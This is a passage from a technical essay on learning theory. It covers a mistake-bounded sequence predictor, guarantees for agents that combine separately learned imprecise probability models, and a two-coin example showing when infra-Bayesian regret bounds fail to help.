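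The prediction algorithm looks up all the earlier places where the current phrase occurred and predicts the symbol that most often came next. If the phrase has occurred eight times, followed five times by 0 and three times by 1, it predicts 0. If the next symbol is 1, the algorithm keeps only the three places followed by 1. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining places, so the algorithm makes at most m(1 + log₂ n) mistakes on a sequence of n symbols made up of m phrases. For a million symbols and 30 phrases, that is fewer than 630 mistakes. The algorithm stores only the compressed sequence, and each prediction takes time polynomial in the compressed size.

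This is the combination of guarantees that a frugal language needs, but only for prediction. The setting has no actions, chances or credal sets. The algorithm also learns the reusable parts from one complete sequence, so it never has to join parts learned from separate data.

### Good parts and a good whole

None of these results guarantees that an agent will do well with a joint model built from separately learned imprecise parts, but a weaker guarantee is easy to prove. If each of ten components has a credal set that contains the true distribution with probability at least 99 percent, then all ten sets do with probability at least 90 percent, even if the data sets are related. When all ten do, their unknown interaction contains the true joint distribution, and the agent's plan has an expected payoff at least as high as its lower expectation. If the agent combines the sets under strong independence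 instead, the guarantee also requires that the components actually be independent. So the agent will probably not overestimate its plan's expected payoff, but it may miss much better plans.

An agent that learns components separately may never learn how they depend on each other. Suppose two fair coins are tossed every day. In one possible world they always match, and in the other they never do. The agent has unlimited separate records of each coin, and every day it guesses whether the coins match, earning 1 if it is right. It never sees the two coins together or learns whether its guesses were right. The separate records look the same in both worlds, so the agent guesses the same way in both, and its expected payoffs in the two worlds add up to 1 per day. Over N days, its expected total is therefore at most N/2 in at least one world, where guessing right every day would earn N. It falls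 short by at least N/2 even though it knows each coin's chance of heads exactly.

This would not be a failure in terms of infra-Bayesian regret if the agent's hypothesis was that two fair coins interact in an unknown way. Someone who knew only that hypothesis could guarantee at most 0.5 per day, by guessing at random, so an agent that also guesses at random has no regret. The regret bounds are useful only if the hypothesis class includes the connection between the parts and the agent can learn it from the data. The learners in Kosoy, in Appel and Kosoy, and in Kosoy and Pathak all observe the complete outcome after every round. In the coin game, seeing both coins together on one day would be enough to tell the two worlds apart.
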